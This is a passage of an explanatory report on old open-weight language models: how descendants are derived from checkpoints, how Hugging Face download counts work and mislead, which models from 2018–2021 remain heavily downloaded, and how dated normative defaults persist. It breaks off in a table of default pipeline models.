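# Old open-weight models and their descendants: how they stay in circulation and what norms they carry

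## What open-weight checkpoints are and how other models are made from them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that turn an input into an output, and a language model may have from a hundred million to more than a trillion of them. Once a developer has published the weights, other people can copy them, train them further, shrink them and publish the results, even years after the developer has lost interest. Language models learn norms from their training text, including how to describe people and which words are acceptable. An old model continues to reflect the norms of its time for as long as people use it, and models built from it may too.

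A model is open-weight if its weights can be downloaded, whatever its licence says about the rest, while open source requires more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges models on a scale of access. The scale starts with models that nobody outside the company can use, followed by models available through an app or a programming interface, and then models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. At the far end are the few models whose developers also publish the training data and code. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source.

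People usually publish these models on a hub, a site that hosts model files for download. The largest is Hugging Face, where each model has a repository with its files, a history of changes and usually a model card, a page that documents the model. At the end of November 2026 the site hosted more than three million public models, a million datasets and 1.5 million small applications, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's fall report by 凤凰网. Users had added about two million repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of the year.

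### A file that stays as it was

A checkpoint is a saved, fixed set of a model's weights. Hugging Face's *How do Transformers work?*, a chapter of its free course, distinguishes it from the architecture, which is the model's layers and the operations in each, without any learned weights. BERT, a language model that Google released in October 2018, is an architecture, while bert-base-cased, a set of weights that Google's team trained for it, is a checkpoint. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes the usual loading procedure, in which the software first builds the architecture with random weights and then replaces these with the weights from the checkpoint file. Until they are replaced, the model produces noise, because everything it learned is in the file.

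The weights get their values in pretraining. They start out random, and a program adjusts them for up to several weeks while the model predicts missing words in a very large body of text. Nobody labels the text or marks which parts to imitate. When training stops, the developer saves the weights, so only text written before then can have shaped them.

According to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, loading a checkpoint by name downloads it and saves a copy on the user's machine. If the developer later uploads a corrected file, new downloads will include it, but existing copies on other people's disks and in their repositories stay the same until someone replaces them. Some users keep to one version on purpose. For models that come with their own code, Hugging Face advises requesting an exact revision by its identifier, in case the code in the repository has changed.

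The provider of a hosted model can replace it without users doing anything. Somebody who opened ChatGPT in 2023 and opens it today reaches a different model at the same address. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists other things the provider of a closed model can do, such as update its safety filters, monitor how people use it, cut off access or shut the system down. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this to downloaded copies. Bengio and colleagues add that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt one. A hub can take a repository down, which stops many casual users, but nobody can recall the copies that people already have.

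Anyone with a copy of a model is free to change it, within limits. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for fully open models and so is not a neutral source, points out that an organisation can keep using an old checkpoint and train it further, but cannot rebuild it from a different mixture of data unless the developer has released the data and the recipe. Mozilla's count suggests that developers rarely do. This seriously limits what can be done about dated norms, because the most direct remedy would be to retrain the model from scratch on newer text, and for most models only the original developer could do that.

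### Models that write and models that sort

Most people know language models as chatbots, which write. Models of this type, the GPT type, learn by predicting the next word from the words before it, and so they can continue a text indefinitely. BERT learned differently. Its training hid words in the middle of sentences and had the model fill them in from the context on both sides. That makes for a model that is good at representing a sentence and of little use for composing one. (A third type, with parts of both, suits translation and summaries.)

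People mainly use BERT-type models as classifiers or embedding models. A classifier adds a small layer on top of the model and assigns each text a label, such as spam or not spam, complaint or praise, abusive or acceptable. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version of BERT), and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search engine built on an embedding model turns the query into a list, compares it with the lists for all the documents, and returns the documents whose lists are closest.

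The oldest models still in wide use are mostly of this second, sorting kind. They are small by present standards and do routine jobs. In its spring survey of the hub, Hugging Face (2026) noted that models with a few hundred million parameters handle search, tagging and document processing. It also reported that the median size of a downloaded model rose only from 326 million parameters in 2023 to 406 million in 2025, while the largest models grew enormously.

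This matters for norms because a sorting model's assumptions are hard to see. If a chatbot's answer assumes that an engineer is a man, a reader can notice and object. But if an embedding model places "engineer" a little nearer to men's CVs than to women's, it only slightly changes the order of search results, and the recruiter has nothing to compare them with.

### Five ways to make a descendant

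A descendant is any model made from an earlier checkpoint, and that checkpoint is its base model. People build on existing checkpoints mainly because pretraining is expensive.

The most familiar way to make a new model from a checkpoint is fine-tuning, which means training the checkpoint further on new data, usually a much smaller set for one task. Someone might train a general English model on scientific papers, or on a few thousand customer emails labeled by topic. The training can adjust all the weights, or the developer can freeze some layers and adjust the rest. The architecture stays the same. Hugging Face explains that fine-tuning needs so little data because it draws on what the base model acquired in pretraining. Much of that learning remains in the new model, although it takes an experiment to find out whether any particular norm does.

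An adapter is a small set of new weights that changes a base model's behaviour without altering the base's own weights. The best-known type is LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021. An adapter file holds only the new weights, so it is small and cannot be used without the base. The course notes *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) tell students to publish an adapter by default and to state the exact base model and revision it belongs to. An adapter trained for one checkpoint will not generally work properly on its successor, so anyone who depends on the adapter has to keep the old base as well. A developer can instead merge the adapter into the base and publish the result as a full model.

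People also call that folding "merging", but a merge in the stricter sense combines the weights of several checkpoints without further training. The simplest kind averages two fine-tunes of the same base, number by number. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* gives an example with two hobbyists' models as parents, InfinityRP-v1-7B and mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v4. A merge can change any of the weights but normally keeps the architecture. Since merging uses no new text, the resulting model can draw only on what its parents learned.

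Quantization means storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding slightly changes most of the weights, but it does not change the architecture or involve further training, since the aim is to get the same behaviour on a cheaper machine. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests that developers upload quantized versions to separate repositories for users with limited computing power, which is one reason a single model can appear on the hub many times.

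Distillation differs from the other methods because no weights need to pass from the old model to the new one. The developer trains a second model, often a smaller one, to imitate the first model's outputs or internal values. DistilBERT was made from BERT in this way, and Google used distillation for the smaller models in its Gemma 2 family. The new model can have a different architecture and completely different weights, and still behave much like the old one. Distillation is also the hardest kind of descent to trace. A Hugging Face repository can name its base model and its relation to that model, but the site has labels for only four relations (fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version) and none for distillation.

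Descendants can have descendants of their own, and the resulting chain or tree is a model's lineage. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used these family trees to study 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of derivation away from an original. Sometimes a model's name is enough to show its history. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page, which lists currently popular models, included a repository whose name begins with "Qwen3.8-27B", has "Uncensored" in the middle and ends in "GGUF". Qwen3.8-27B is a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, "Uncensored" indicates that someone has tried to remove its refusals, and GGUF is a file format common for quantized copies.

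### Bias and staleness

A normative default is a judgement about people, wording or conduct that a model applies when nobody has specified one. For example, Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a model translating a Turkish sentence about a doctor into English usually has to pick one of the two, and it relies on a normative default if the user has not told it which. Every model needs such defaults, and a classifier for abusive comments consists almost entirely of them.

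Normative staleness is the gap between a model's normative defaults and the norms of the people it is used on, when those norms have changed since its training. It is easy to confuse with bias, which Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* defines as a stereotype or performance difference that affects some groups of people. The two differ in what people thought of the default when the model was new.

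Suppose a model from 2018, translating from Turkish, calls a doctor "he" and a nurse "she". This was bias in 2018, as it is now. Researchers had published criticism of such links between jobs and genders before BERT existed, and a careful developer could have tested for them before release.

If the same model has to complete "The capital of Ukraine is", it will probably favour "Kiev", the spelling that comes from Russian, because English-language newspapers overwhelmingly used it at the time. The Associated Press switched to "Kyiv", from the Ukrainian, in August 2019, and other outlets followed. A tester who compared the model with ordinary usage in 2018 would have found nothing wrong. The file has not changed since then, but an editor would now correct the spelling.

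The line between stale and biased defaults is not always sharp. Ukraine's foreign ministry began its campaign against "Kiev" in October 2018, the month BERT was released, so some Ukrainians already objected to the default spelling when the model came out. Whether a default counts as stale or biased can depend on whose norms are used, which is why the definition refers to the people the model is used on rather than to norms in general. A default can meet the definition because there is a gap between norms, whether or not the newer norm is better.

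Tests at release can in principle catch a bias, but they cannot catch staleness, because a model goes out of date only later, without any change to its weights. The provider of a hosted service can then correct the default for all its users at once, whereas each holder of a downloaded checkpoint has to notice the problem and deal with it separately.

How much this matters in practice depends on which old checkpoints people still download and run, and how far their families of descendants extend. It also depends on which of an old model's defaults turn up in the new one when somebody fine-tunes, merges, compresses or imitates it. Download counts and lineage records help show which models are still in circulation, but only tests on the models themselves can settle which defaults are inherited. Both questions matter, because a dated default does little harm in a model that nobody runs, and a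 popular old model is not much of a concern if its descendants lose its defaults.

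## How downloads are counted and what a count can show

The download figure on a Hugging Face model page counts how many times people or programs have requested one particular file in the repository from Hugging Face's servers, often a tiny file with no weights in it. It does not show how many people have taken a copy of the model. These figures are still the main public evidence of which old models people run. Hugging Face describes them to researchers as "useful but imperfect", and for old models the imperfections are large.

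### Which requests count

A repository usually contains a short configuration file, a vocabulary and the weights, which for a large model can be split into dozens of files. Some repositories also offer the same weights in two or three formats. If every file counted, one person fetching one model could register as dozens of downloads. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the company avoids this by counting only requests for certain "query files". Unless a library has its own rule, the query file is config.json, which describes the model's architecture, or one of three less common equivalents.

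When someone loads bert-base-cased, the BERT checkpoint from 2018, their program first requests config.json, which adds one to the download count. It then requests the vocabulary and the weights, which add nothing. Someone who requests only config.json, a text file of less than a kilobyte, also adds one to the count, while someone who downloads only the weights through a direct link adds nothing.

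In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher was annoyed to find that Hugging Face counted neither downloads by direct link nor downloads through its own Python package. The publisher then added a dummy config.yaml unrelated to the model, and Hugging Face counted requests for that file.

Libraries, the software packages that load models, can set their own query files. For the nemo library, every file ending in .nemo counts. All GGUF files count because each one is self-contained. If a GGUF repository offers the same model at ten levels of precision, copying the whole repository counts as ten downloads, although Hugging Face notes that most people download a single file.

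These differences make it risky to compare an old model with the GGUF copies of a new one. Comparing old text models with each other is safer, since most of them load through the same few libraries. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that Transformers and Sentence Transformers accounted for 82% of downloads of the 3,000 most-downloaded models in a snapshot taken on 9 July 2026.

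*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 open language models, takes its download totals from Hugging Face's own counters. Hugging Face's counting rule therefore applies to those totals, even though the report defines a download more broadly, as "any HTTP request to the model file hosting endpoint". Under that definition, fetching a model with weights in thirty pieces once would count as more than thirty downloads. The survey's scope is a more important limit for old models. It tracks only models released since ChatGPT and leaves out embedding models, so it does not include BERT and its relatives.

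### Thirty days and all time

Hugging Face publishes two download totals for each model, one for the last 30 days and one for all time. The model's page shows the 30-day total, which can fall because the oldest day drops out of the count each day. A program has to request the all-time total separately. In the forum thread *Model download statistics*, an academic who was collecting daily figures in March 2025 asked why the count for OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper small had fallen overnight. The academic had probably mistaken the 30-day figure for a running total.

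For an old model, the 30-day figure is usually more informative than the all-time total. A model that was popular in 2021 but has since fallen out of use keeps its all-time total, while its 30-day figure falls towards zero. Outsiders generally cannot look up downloads for any other period. They can work out a model's downloads during 2025, for example, only if someone saved its all-time total at the start and end of that year.

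That works as long as the all-time total never falls, but in June 2026 it fell for at least three recent models. A user posted the readings in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026). Between 8 and 13 June, the total for Qwen3.5-4B fell 8.6%, from 19.7 million to 18.0 million. The total for the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fell 3.6%, and the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell 10.4%. A Hugging Face employee replied that this was a known issue and that the team was working on it, but didn't give a cause.

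### What inflates the count, and what it misses

Hugging Face counts some requests as downloads even though they transfer no model. It counts both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which fetch only details about the file, such as its size and version. When Hugging Face's standard software loads a model that is already on the machine, it normally sends a HEAD request to check that the saved copy is current. So a computer that downloaded BERT in 2022 and has started the same program every morning since has probably added one to the count each morning.

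Other requests come from the same people downloading the same file repeatedly. Many companies run software in containers, which often start with an empty disk, so each restart can mean another download. Developers also run automated tests whenever someone changes the code, and tests that need a language model usually load a small one. Lambert and Brand warn that tests, bots and repeated downloads inflate the counts of small models in particular, and most of the old models still in wide use are small.

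Hugging Face's own systems have added to the download counts. In the forum thread *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, a user named jodiak reported about 11 downloads for a private model they had uploaded but never used. A staff member confirmed that the company's hosted service for running models raised a model's count whenever it loaded the model. The exchange is old, and the company may have fixed the problem since. Coding agents are a newer source of automated requests, and their traffic to the hub is growing, according to Hugging Face's *agent usage*, a dataset with records from April 2026 onwards.

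Hugging Face corrects for some repeat downloads of datasets, but not of models. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, everything that one internet address fetches from a dataset within five minutes counts as a single download. Even the figures that organisations get about their own models through a paid service include repeat downloads by the same user, according to the service's documentation, *Publisher Analytics*. Organisations on the Enterprise Plus plan can pay extra for logs of the individual requests for their models. These logs separate HEAD from GET requests and include a scrambled identifier for each user or address, so an organisation could estimate how many different users it has, which outsiders cannot do.

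Outsiders can remove sudden spikes from the counts. Lambert and Brand dropped days that lay far outside a model's usual range, measured by the spread of the middle half of its daily counts, though only from data up to July 2025. A filter like that might catch cases like the 758 million downloads in one month that a user called llama-anon questioned in *Report*, on a model's discussion page. It does not remove downloads caused by tests and restarts, which happen every day and look like steady use.

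The count also misses a lot of use. An organisation that copies a model to its own servers adds one download, however many texts it then processes. Cloud companies can serve customers from their own copies, and some people get models from other hosts, such as the Chinese hub ModelScope. Users who have pinned an exact revision are mostly not counted again after their first download, because the standard software does not check for updates to a version that cannot change.

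Download counts are most likely to miss the least maintained installations, which is a problem for anyone studying dated norms. Suppose a bank installed a complaint classifier in 2020 and has run it unchanged ever since. Hugging Face's records would show one download in 2020 and none afterwards, even though the classifier is still in use and nobody has reviewed its defaults for six years.

Downloads of a model's descendants are counted separately from its own. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report, reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models, of which Qwen itself had published only 54. Downloading one of the others adds nothing to Qwen's own count. Loading an adapter, however, normally registers a download for the base model too.

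### What 1.55 billion downloads can mean

The small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which dates from 2021, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire. Those months have 212 days:

1,550,000,000 ÷ 212 ≈ 7.3 million downloads a day

That is about 85 downloads a second. Two other counts suggest that the figure is not the result of one unusual week. Cloudsmith's *top 10 most popular llm models on hugging face* (2026) puts the model at 142 million downloads a month in January, or about 4.7 million a day. Friedman's July snapshot has it at 255.4 million in 30 days, or 8.5 million a day. The average for the seven months falls between these two daily rates.

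These downloads cannot all come from new users. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, and at 7.3 million downloads a day the model would have reached all of them in less than two days. People can download without an account, but one person per download over the seven months would still be nearly a fifth of the world's population. The model had 5,156 likes, one for every 300,000 downloads.

A fairly small number of busy systems could produce the same total. If 10,000 companies each started a new server every two minutes, and each server downloaded the model, that would make 7.2 million downloads a day. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody outside Hugging Face knows the real mix of downloads. The growth during the year also looks more like automation than new users. The number of people using a five-year-old model is unlikely to rise by 80% in six months, though coding agents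 may be choosing it for new projects.

An automated test and a live service send the same request, so a download count cannot distinguish testing from production use. Friedman points out that a downloaded model may never run, or may run billions of times. Cloudsmith, a software vendor, goes further than the data allow when it calls download counts the most reliable measure of real-world usefulness. So does theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, when it links high counts to models that companies have built into their production systems.

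The figure is good evidence that a lot of software with this model's name written into it still runs every day. The model is therefore still in circulation, unlike an old file with a large all-time total but no recent requests. If Hugging Face removed the repository, many programs without a saved copy would stop working. The count does not provide an estimate of how many people's search results or job applications pass through the model.

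### Models that seem to date from 2022

Hugging Face began to store the creation dates of repositories on 2 March 2022. Every repository that already existed carries the same timestamp from that day. GPT-J, a text generator that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021, therefore appears to be from March 2022, and so does BERT, which is more than three years older than its timestamp. When The AI Wire reports that thirteen of the 25 most-downloaded models date from 2022, this means 2022 or earlier.

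Hugging Face's download records go back further than its listed creation dates. A sample in its documentation for publishers has daily figures for the model CodeBERTa-small-v1 from January 2021. Dividing a repository's all-time downloads by the age implied by its listed creation date therefore gives too high a rate for the oldest models.

A date can also be too late because somebody has uploaded an old model again, so a copy of a 2019 checkpoint uploaded last week is dated last week. The relevant date for norms is that of the training text, which was written before either upload. BERT learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books, all written before October 2018, so a chart that dates BERT to 2022 makes its norms look at least three years newer than they are.

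### The drop in October 2026

In October 2026 Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, described a drop of about 30% in download rates on Hugging Face. The suspected cause is a change in how the company counts downloads. Filtering out bots or no longer counting some HEAD requests, for example, would immediately lower the rates even if people used models as before.

The drop could also have come from the users' side. A popular library might have started checking its saved copies less often, or a large cloud company might have begun serving models from its own cache. A real loss of interest in open models is possible but less plausible, because the number of public models on the site kept growing, from 2.96 million in the mid-year report, according to The AI Wire, to more than three million at the end of November.

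The fall in June makes a change in counting a more plausible explanation for the October drop. Users cannot reduce an all-time total, so Hugging Face must have caused the June fall. The October drop is harder to interpret because a download rate can fall when the counting changes or when users download less, and whether the two episodes are connected is unknown. An explanation from Hugging Face for the October drop is hard to find. Comparing the drop across models would help identify the cause. A new counting rule should affect thousands of unrelated models on the same day, whereas a change by one big customer should mainly affect the models it uses.

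Until the cause is known, a fall in an old model's downloads between summer and winter 2026 is poor evidence that people are retiring it. Comparing models within the same month avoids most of the problem, but perhaps not all of it. If Hugging Face did stop counting some automated requests, small old models would have lost more counted downloads than large new ones, which would also have changed the rankings.

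## Which old models are still downloaded, and how long models last

Almost all downloads on Hugging Face go to a small fraction of its models, and many of the most-downloaded ones date from 2022 or earlier. Most other models attract little interest, which usually fades within weeks. Models that generate text tend to gain and lose users faster than embedding models and classifiers.

### The rankings of 2026

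On 14 August 2026 Hugging Face published *State of Open Models: Summer 2026 Observations*, with figures for the first seven months of the year. According to The AI Wire's summary, none of the 25 most-downloaded models came out in 2026. Thirteen were dated 2022, which on Hugging Face can also mean any earlier year. Only one of the 25 was also among the 25 most-liked models.

The ranking somewhat favours older models because, according to theCUBE Research, it covers downloads during 2026, so a model released in June had only a few weeks to collect them. But the gap is much too wide for a late start to explain. In Friedman's July snapshot, the nine models after all-MiniLM-L6-v2 averaged about 49 million downloads each in 30 days. Hugging Face's fall report, published on 30 November, includes totals for two successful new releases. 凤凰网 reports these as 1.25 million for Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B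 and 2.44 million for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a total that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would pass in about seven hours at its July rate.

Downloads are also highly concentrated. The summer report found that 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. About 2.5 million models, or 85.6%, had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and many of them have probably never had a user other than their uploader.

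Forty entries from Hugging Face's dataset of model cards, copied in late July 2026, give an idea of what these models are. They include training exercises, test runs, copies of other people's models and a chatbot that imitates Shakespeare. Thirty-two of the forty had no downloads. The most downloaded, with 588 downloads, was also the oldest repository, a 2023 conversion of a Chinese-to-English translation model. Forty entries are far too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the summer report's figures.

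### Five old models

The table lists five well-known models that are old by the field's standards. BERT and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 sort text, while OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 generate text. OpenAI's CLIP matches images with descriptions, and many image generators use its text encoder to interpret the user's prompt.

The BERT figure, 60.4 million, comes from techfordev's *bert-base-uncased*, an undated copy of Hugging Face's data on the most popular BERT checkpoint. It is labeled there as an all-time total but is probably the 30-day figure. The Llama 3.1 figure is only an upper limit, because it covers all of Meta's Llama families together. The software vendor MoClaw counted 29.6 million downloads across Meta's Llama repositories in a snapshot of the top 1,000 models in April 2026. The CLIP figure, from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, is a share of downloads over five years.

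| Model | First released | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | 60.4 million, probably in 30 days (techfordev) |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | outside the top ten in July 2026 (Friedman) |
| CLIP | 2021 | 2.1% of filtered downloads, 2020–2025, for one large version (*Economies of Open Intelligence*) |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 2021 | 255.4 million in 30 days, July 2026 (Friedman) |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | at most 29.6 million, April 2026 (MoClaw) |

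Downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 have risen steeply despite the model's age. Copies of a Hugging Face page show 29.4 million downloads a month in June 2024 and 89.8 million in April 2025. By July 2026 the figure was nearly nine times what it had been two years earlier, a doubling about every eight months. Automated programs probably account for much of this growth, but there is no sign that they are moving to a newer model.

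Other checkpoints from the same period have almost disappeared. Hugging Face keeps Google's original BERT checkpoints together on a page, *BERT community*, which describes them as "historical". In June 2026 the Chinese version had 484,000 downloads a month, a large version for answering questions had 26,600, and another large version, bert-large-cased-whole-word-masking, had 349. These models share an architecture and are about equally old, so age alone does not determine which ones last. Anyone interested in norms also needs to know which BERT checkpoint is in use, because the Chinese one was trained on Chinese Wikipedia and its defaults may be quite different from those of the English ones.

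People also still build new models on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. The forty entries from July include a fine-tune of GPT-2 uploaded that month, more than seven years after OpenAI released the original, and two new models based on Llama 3.1. None of the three had any downloads. New descendants show that people still experiment with an old model, but downloads are stronger evidence that anyone relies on it.

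### Five years of weekly downloads

The most detailed historical data come from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Shayne Longpre of MIT and eight colleagues. Four of the nine work at Hugging Face, and the study uses the company's internal records of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user, per model, per day, and leaves out models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 models, out of 1.88 million then on Hugging Face, accounted for 97.6% of downloads.

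The study counts each user only once a day, which makes its totals much lower than those of the public counters. It covers 2.2 billion downloads over five years, while the public counters that Friedman used recorded 2.81 billion in 30 days for only 3,000 models. Downloads had grown in the meantime, but growth doesn't explain the whole gap, because all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone was already at a rate of more than a billion a year in April 2025. Most of the downloads that the public counters record must therefore be repeat requests from the same users.

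The study and the summer report give different counts of rarely used models. By the summer report's figures, about 426,000 models had reached 200 lifetime downloads in 2026, half the study's number from a year earlier. Lifetime totals should not shrink, so the two must have counted differently, but neither explains the gap. In both, more than half of all models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

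The study's main results count a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time, which seriously limits their use for studying old models. The researchers chose this cutoff because models from before 2023 accounted for a disproportionate share of raw downloads, much of which they attribute to outdated software that keeps loading models without using them. Their example is OPT-125M, a small text generator that Meta released in 2022. A popular program for running language models, vLLM, downloads it automatically whenever its developers test their code.

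Ignoring OPT-125M makes sense because nobody reads what it writes in those tests. But the one-year limit also removes the downloads of a company whose search engine has run on the same embedding model since 2021. The researchers are right that a better or more efficient model usually appears well within a year, but people don't necessarily switch to it.

The study's checks suggest that repeated requests within a day cannot fully explain the high download counts of old models. When the researchers lifted the age limit, models based on BERT and CLIP and other embedding models became much more prominent, even though each user still counted only once a day. Many different users or machines must therefore still be fetching these models, although some of the machines are only running daily tests.

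Even with the limit, the BERT checkpoint bert-base-uncased ties for first place in the study's all-time ranking, with 2.9% of downloads. Hugging Face dates it to March 2022, so its downloads probably passed the filter until early 2023, when the model was already more than four years old. The 2.9% is likely an underestimate because it excludes all later downloads.

The study also ranks only models created between August 2024 and August 2025, which excludes BERT however the researchers counted. DeepSeek-R1 comes first with 2.8%. AI World, a site that tracks the industry, attributes this result to counting users rather than requests, which may also have contributed.

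Some old models still appear on the list of new ones. The second most downloaded is stable-diffusion-v1-5, an image generator from 2022. Runway, the company that hosted it, deleted its repository in August 2024, and other users uploaded the model again. A second copy of it and a conversion of CLIP are also in the top ten, and the three together had 4.3% of downloads. The third-placed repository, flux_text_encoders, is a set of components for an image generator from 2024. It contains the text half of CLIP and part of T5, an older Google language model. People who download the newest image software may therefore be running a language model that is several years older without knowing it.

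### Which descendants people download

The researchers hired people to record how each of 2,875 models had been made. These were the 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, and they account for about half of all downloads. Quantized models had almost no downloads before 2023, but their share rose to 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. Adapters and similar forms of light fine-tuning rose from 0.7% in the years up to 2022 to 8.8% in 2025. Merges peaked at 3.8% in 2023 and then fell to 1.3%. The categories overlap, since a merge can also be quantized, so the shares can't be added together. The sample leaves out the huge number of descendants that never became popular.

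Much of the growth comes from groups that repackage other developers' models. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of downloads of models created in the study's last year. They mostly convert new models to run on ordinary computers. Many people who use a popular model have therefore never downloaded anything from its developer.

In the same data, embedding models and classifiers for text made up 75.2% of downloads up to 2022 and 22.9% in 2025. Text generators' share fell from 21.0% to 11.0% in 2023, when image generators became popular, and had recovered to 20.3% by 2025.

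If the one-year limit on the main results also applies to these shares, they describe only downloads of new models, of which text-sorting models are a shrinking part. The shares would then be consistent with the 2026 rankings, where small sorting models are at the top. In Friedman's snapshot, which has no age limit, models for embedding, comparing and ranking text had 28.4% of downloads, compared with 17.6% for text generators. BERT-type models that fill in missing words had another 7.1%.

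### Six weeks on average

Other research makes models seem very short-lived. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi et al., 2025) found that engagement with a model on Hugging Face lasts about six weeks on average. GReverse, a technology site, gives the same average in a 2026 overview of the hub.

Likes tend to arrive early too. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, the fastest start in the site's history according to 凤凰网. After almost three months it had nearly 19,000, about two thirds of them from the first month.

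A few models can last for years even if the average is six weeks, because the average gives every model the same weight. Suppose that 999 models each hold people's interest for five weeks and one holds it for five years (260 weeks). The average is (999 × 5 + 260) ÷ 1,000, or about 5.3 weeks. The one lasting model barely affects the average, even if it has more downloads than all the others combined. Downloads can also continue after engagement drops, because people stop discussing a model once it works but their software keeps downloading it.

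The clearest evidence of fast turnover among popular models comes from text generators. Meta's Llama family was the usual choice for open-weight text generation in 2023 and 2024. By October 2026, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), Meta's share of language-model downloads had fallen from 30% to 5%, and Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for half. The site is run largely by software, so its exact numbers should be treated with some caution, but the trend is consistent with other counts. In April 2026, MoClaw found that Qwen had about six times as many downloads as Llama. Lambert and Brand's *ATOM Report* found that Chinese models as a group had passed American ones in cumulative downloads by August 2025. By March 2026, they were ahead by more than 400 million downloads.

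An old model family's share of downloads can fall even if people download it as much as before. If total downloads grew sixfold while Llama's stayed the same, Llama's share would drop from 30% to 5%. Meta's Llama repositories still had nearly 30 million downloads in April. But most people who download a text generator now choose something newer. Among embedding models, by contrast, one from 2021 is still the most downloaded, and its lead is growing.

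The comparison is imperfect because download counts reflect use differently for the two kinds of model. AI World notes that people who use the chat program LM Studio need to download a model only once, whereas a company's servers may download an embedding model again at every restart. Download counts therefore probably exaggerate how quickly text generators fall out of use. Some of the difference is probably real, though, because people who chat with a model notice when a better one comes out.

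Some very old text generators, such as GPT-2 and OPT-125M, are still downloaded. Both are tiny by current standards and write poorly compared with any recent model. Most of their downloads probably come from tests, courses and experiments. If so, few readers encounter their dated norms, and the old models that matter most in practice are the ones that sort text.

### The mean age of downloads

Rankings and average lifespans each leave out part of the picture. A more useful number for studying dated norms is the mean age of downloads, which is the average age of a model at the moment somebody downloads it. To calculate it for a given month, multiply each model's downloads by its age, add up the results and divide by the total number of downloads:

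mean age of downloads = sum of (downloads × age) ÷ total downloads

In an invented example, a hub has 100 models. An eight-year-old classifier has 30 million downloads this month, and a five-year-old embedding model has 50 million. The other 98 models are six-month-old text generators, with 20 million downloads between them.

(30 × 8 + 50 × 5 + 20 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = 500 ÷ 100 = 5 years

The average age of the models is only about seven months, since 98 of the 100 are new. A visitor browsing the invented hub would therefore see mostly new models, even though the typical download is of a five-year-old model.

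The mean age is more informative when calculated separately for each kind of model. In the example, it is half a year for text generators and 490 ÷ 80, or about 6.1 years, for the two classifiers. The overall mean of five years describes neither group well, and it could fall just because text generators became more popular, even if nobody replaced an old classifier.

The result depends heavily on how downloads are counted. Suppose nine tenths of the two old models' downloads are repeat requests and none of the other models' downloads are. Without the repeats, the old models have 3 million and 5 million downloads, and the mean age falls to 59 ÷ 28, or about 2.1 years. That is less than half the original figure, although the same people are using the same models. A real estimate should therefore use records that count each user once a day, like those in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, but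 without the one-year limit, which would prevent the mean age from ever exceeding a year.

In July 2026, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was nearly five years old and had 9.1% of the downloads in Friedman's sample, so it alone contributed about 0.45 years to the sample's mean age. If BERT's public count of 60.4 million downloads is also typical of that month, BERT added about 0.17 years. Two models out of 3,000 would then account for more than seven months of the mean age.

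A model's age should be counted from its original release, not from the date of a re-uploaded copy. Descendants are harder to date, because a fine-tune of BERT from last week is a new model, but most of what it contains is as old as BERT. If half of the text-generator downloads in the example had instead gone to new fine-tunes of the eight-year-old classifier, the mean age would still be five years by upload date, but 5.75 years by the release date of the original base model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses a similar method to credit developers, following each model's listed parents back to a root. This works only when the uploader has named the parent, and if a merge lists several, the study follows only the first.

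## Why old models stay in use

Some people choose an old model because it is cheap and good enough for their purpose. Many others use one without having chosen it. Their software may load it automatically, or they may have inherited stored data that works only with that model. Deleting a model doesn't necessarily end its use, because anyone with a copy can upload it again.

### Models that load by default

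Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, has a function called pipeline that can label or write text in two or three lines of code. The user names a task, such as "sentiment-analysis", and can also name a model. If the user names only the task, the library downloads a default model, according to Hugging Face's *Quickstart* for the July 2026 version. In the forum thread *Default models for pipeline tasks*, a user printed the full list of defaults from version 4 of the library. It includes these five:

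| Task | Default model | Base model released |
|---|---|---|
| Label a text positive or negative | DistilBERT, fine-tuned on film reviews | 2019 |
| Find names of people, places and organisations | BERT, fine-tuned on news stories from 1996 | 2018 |
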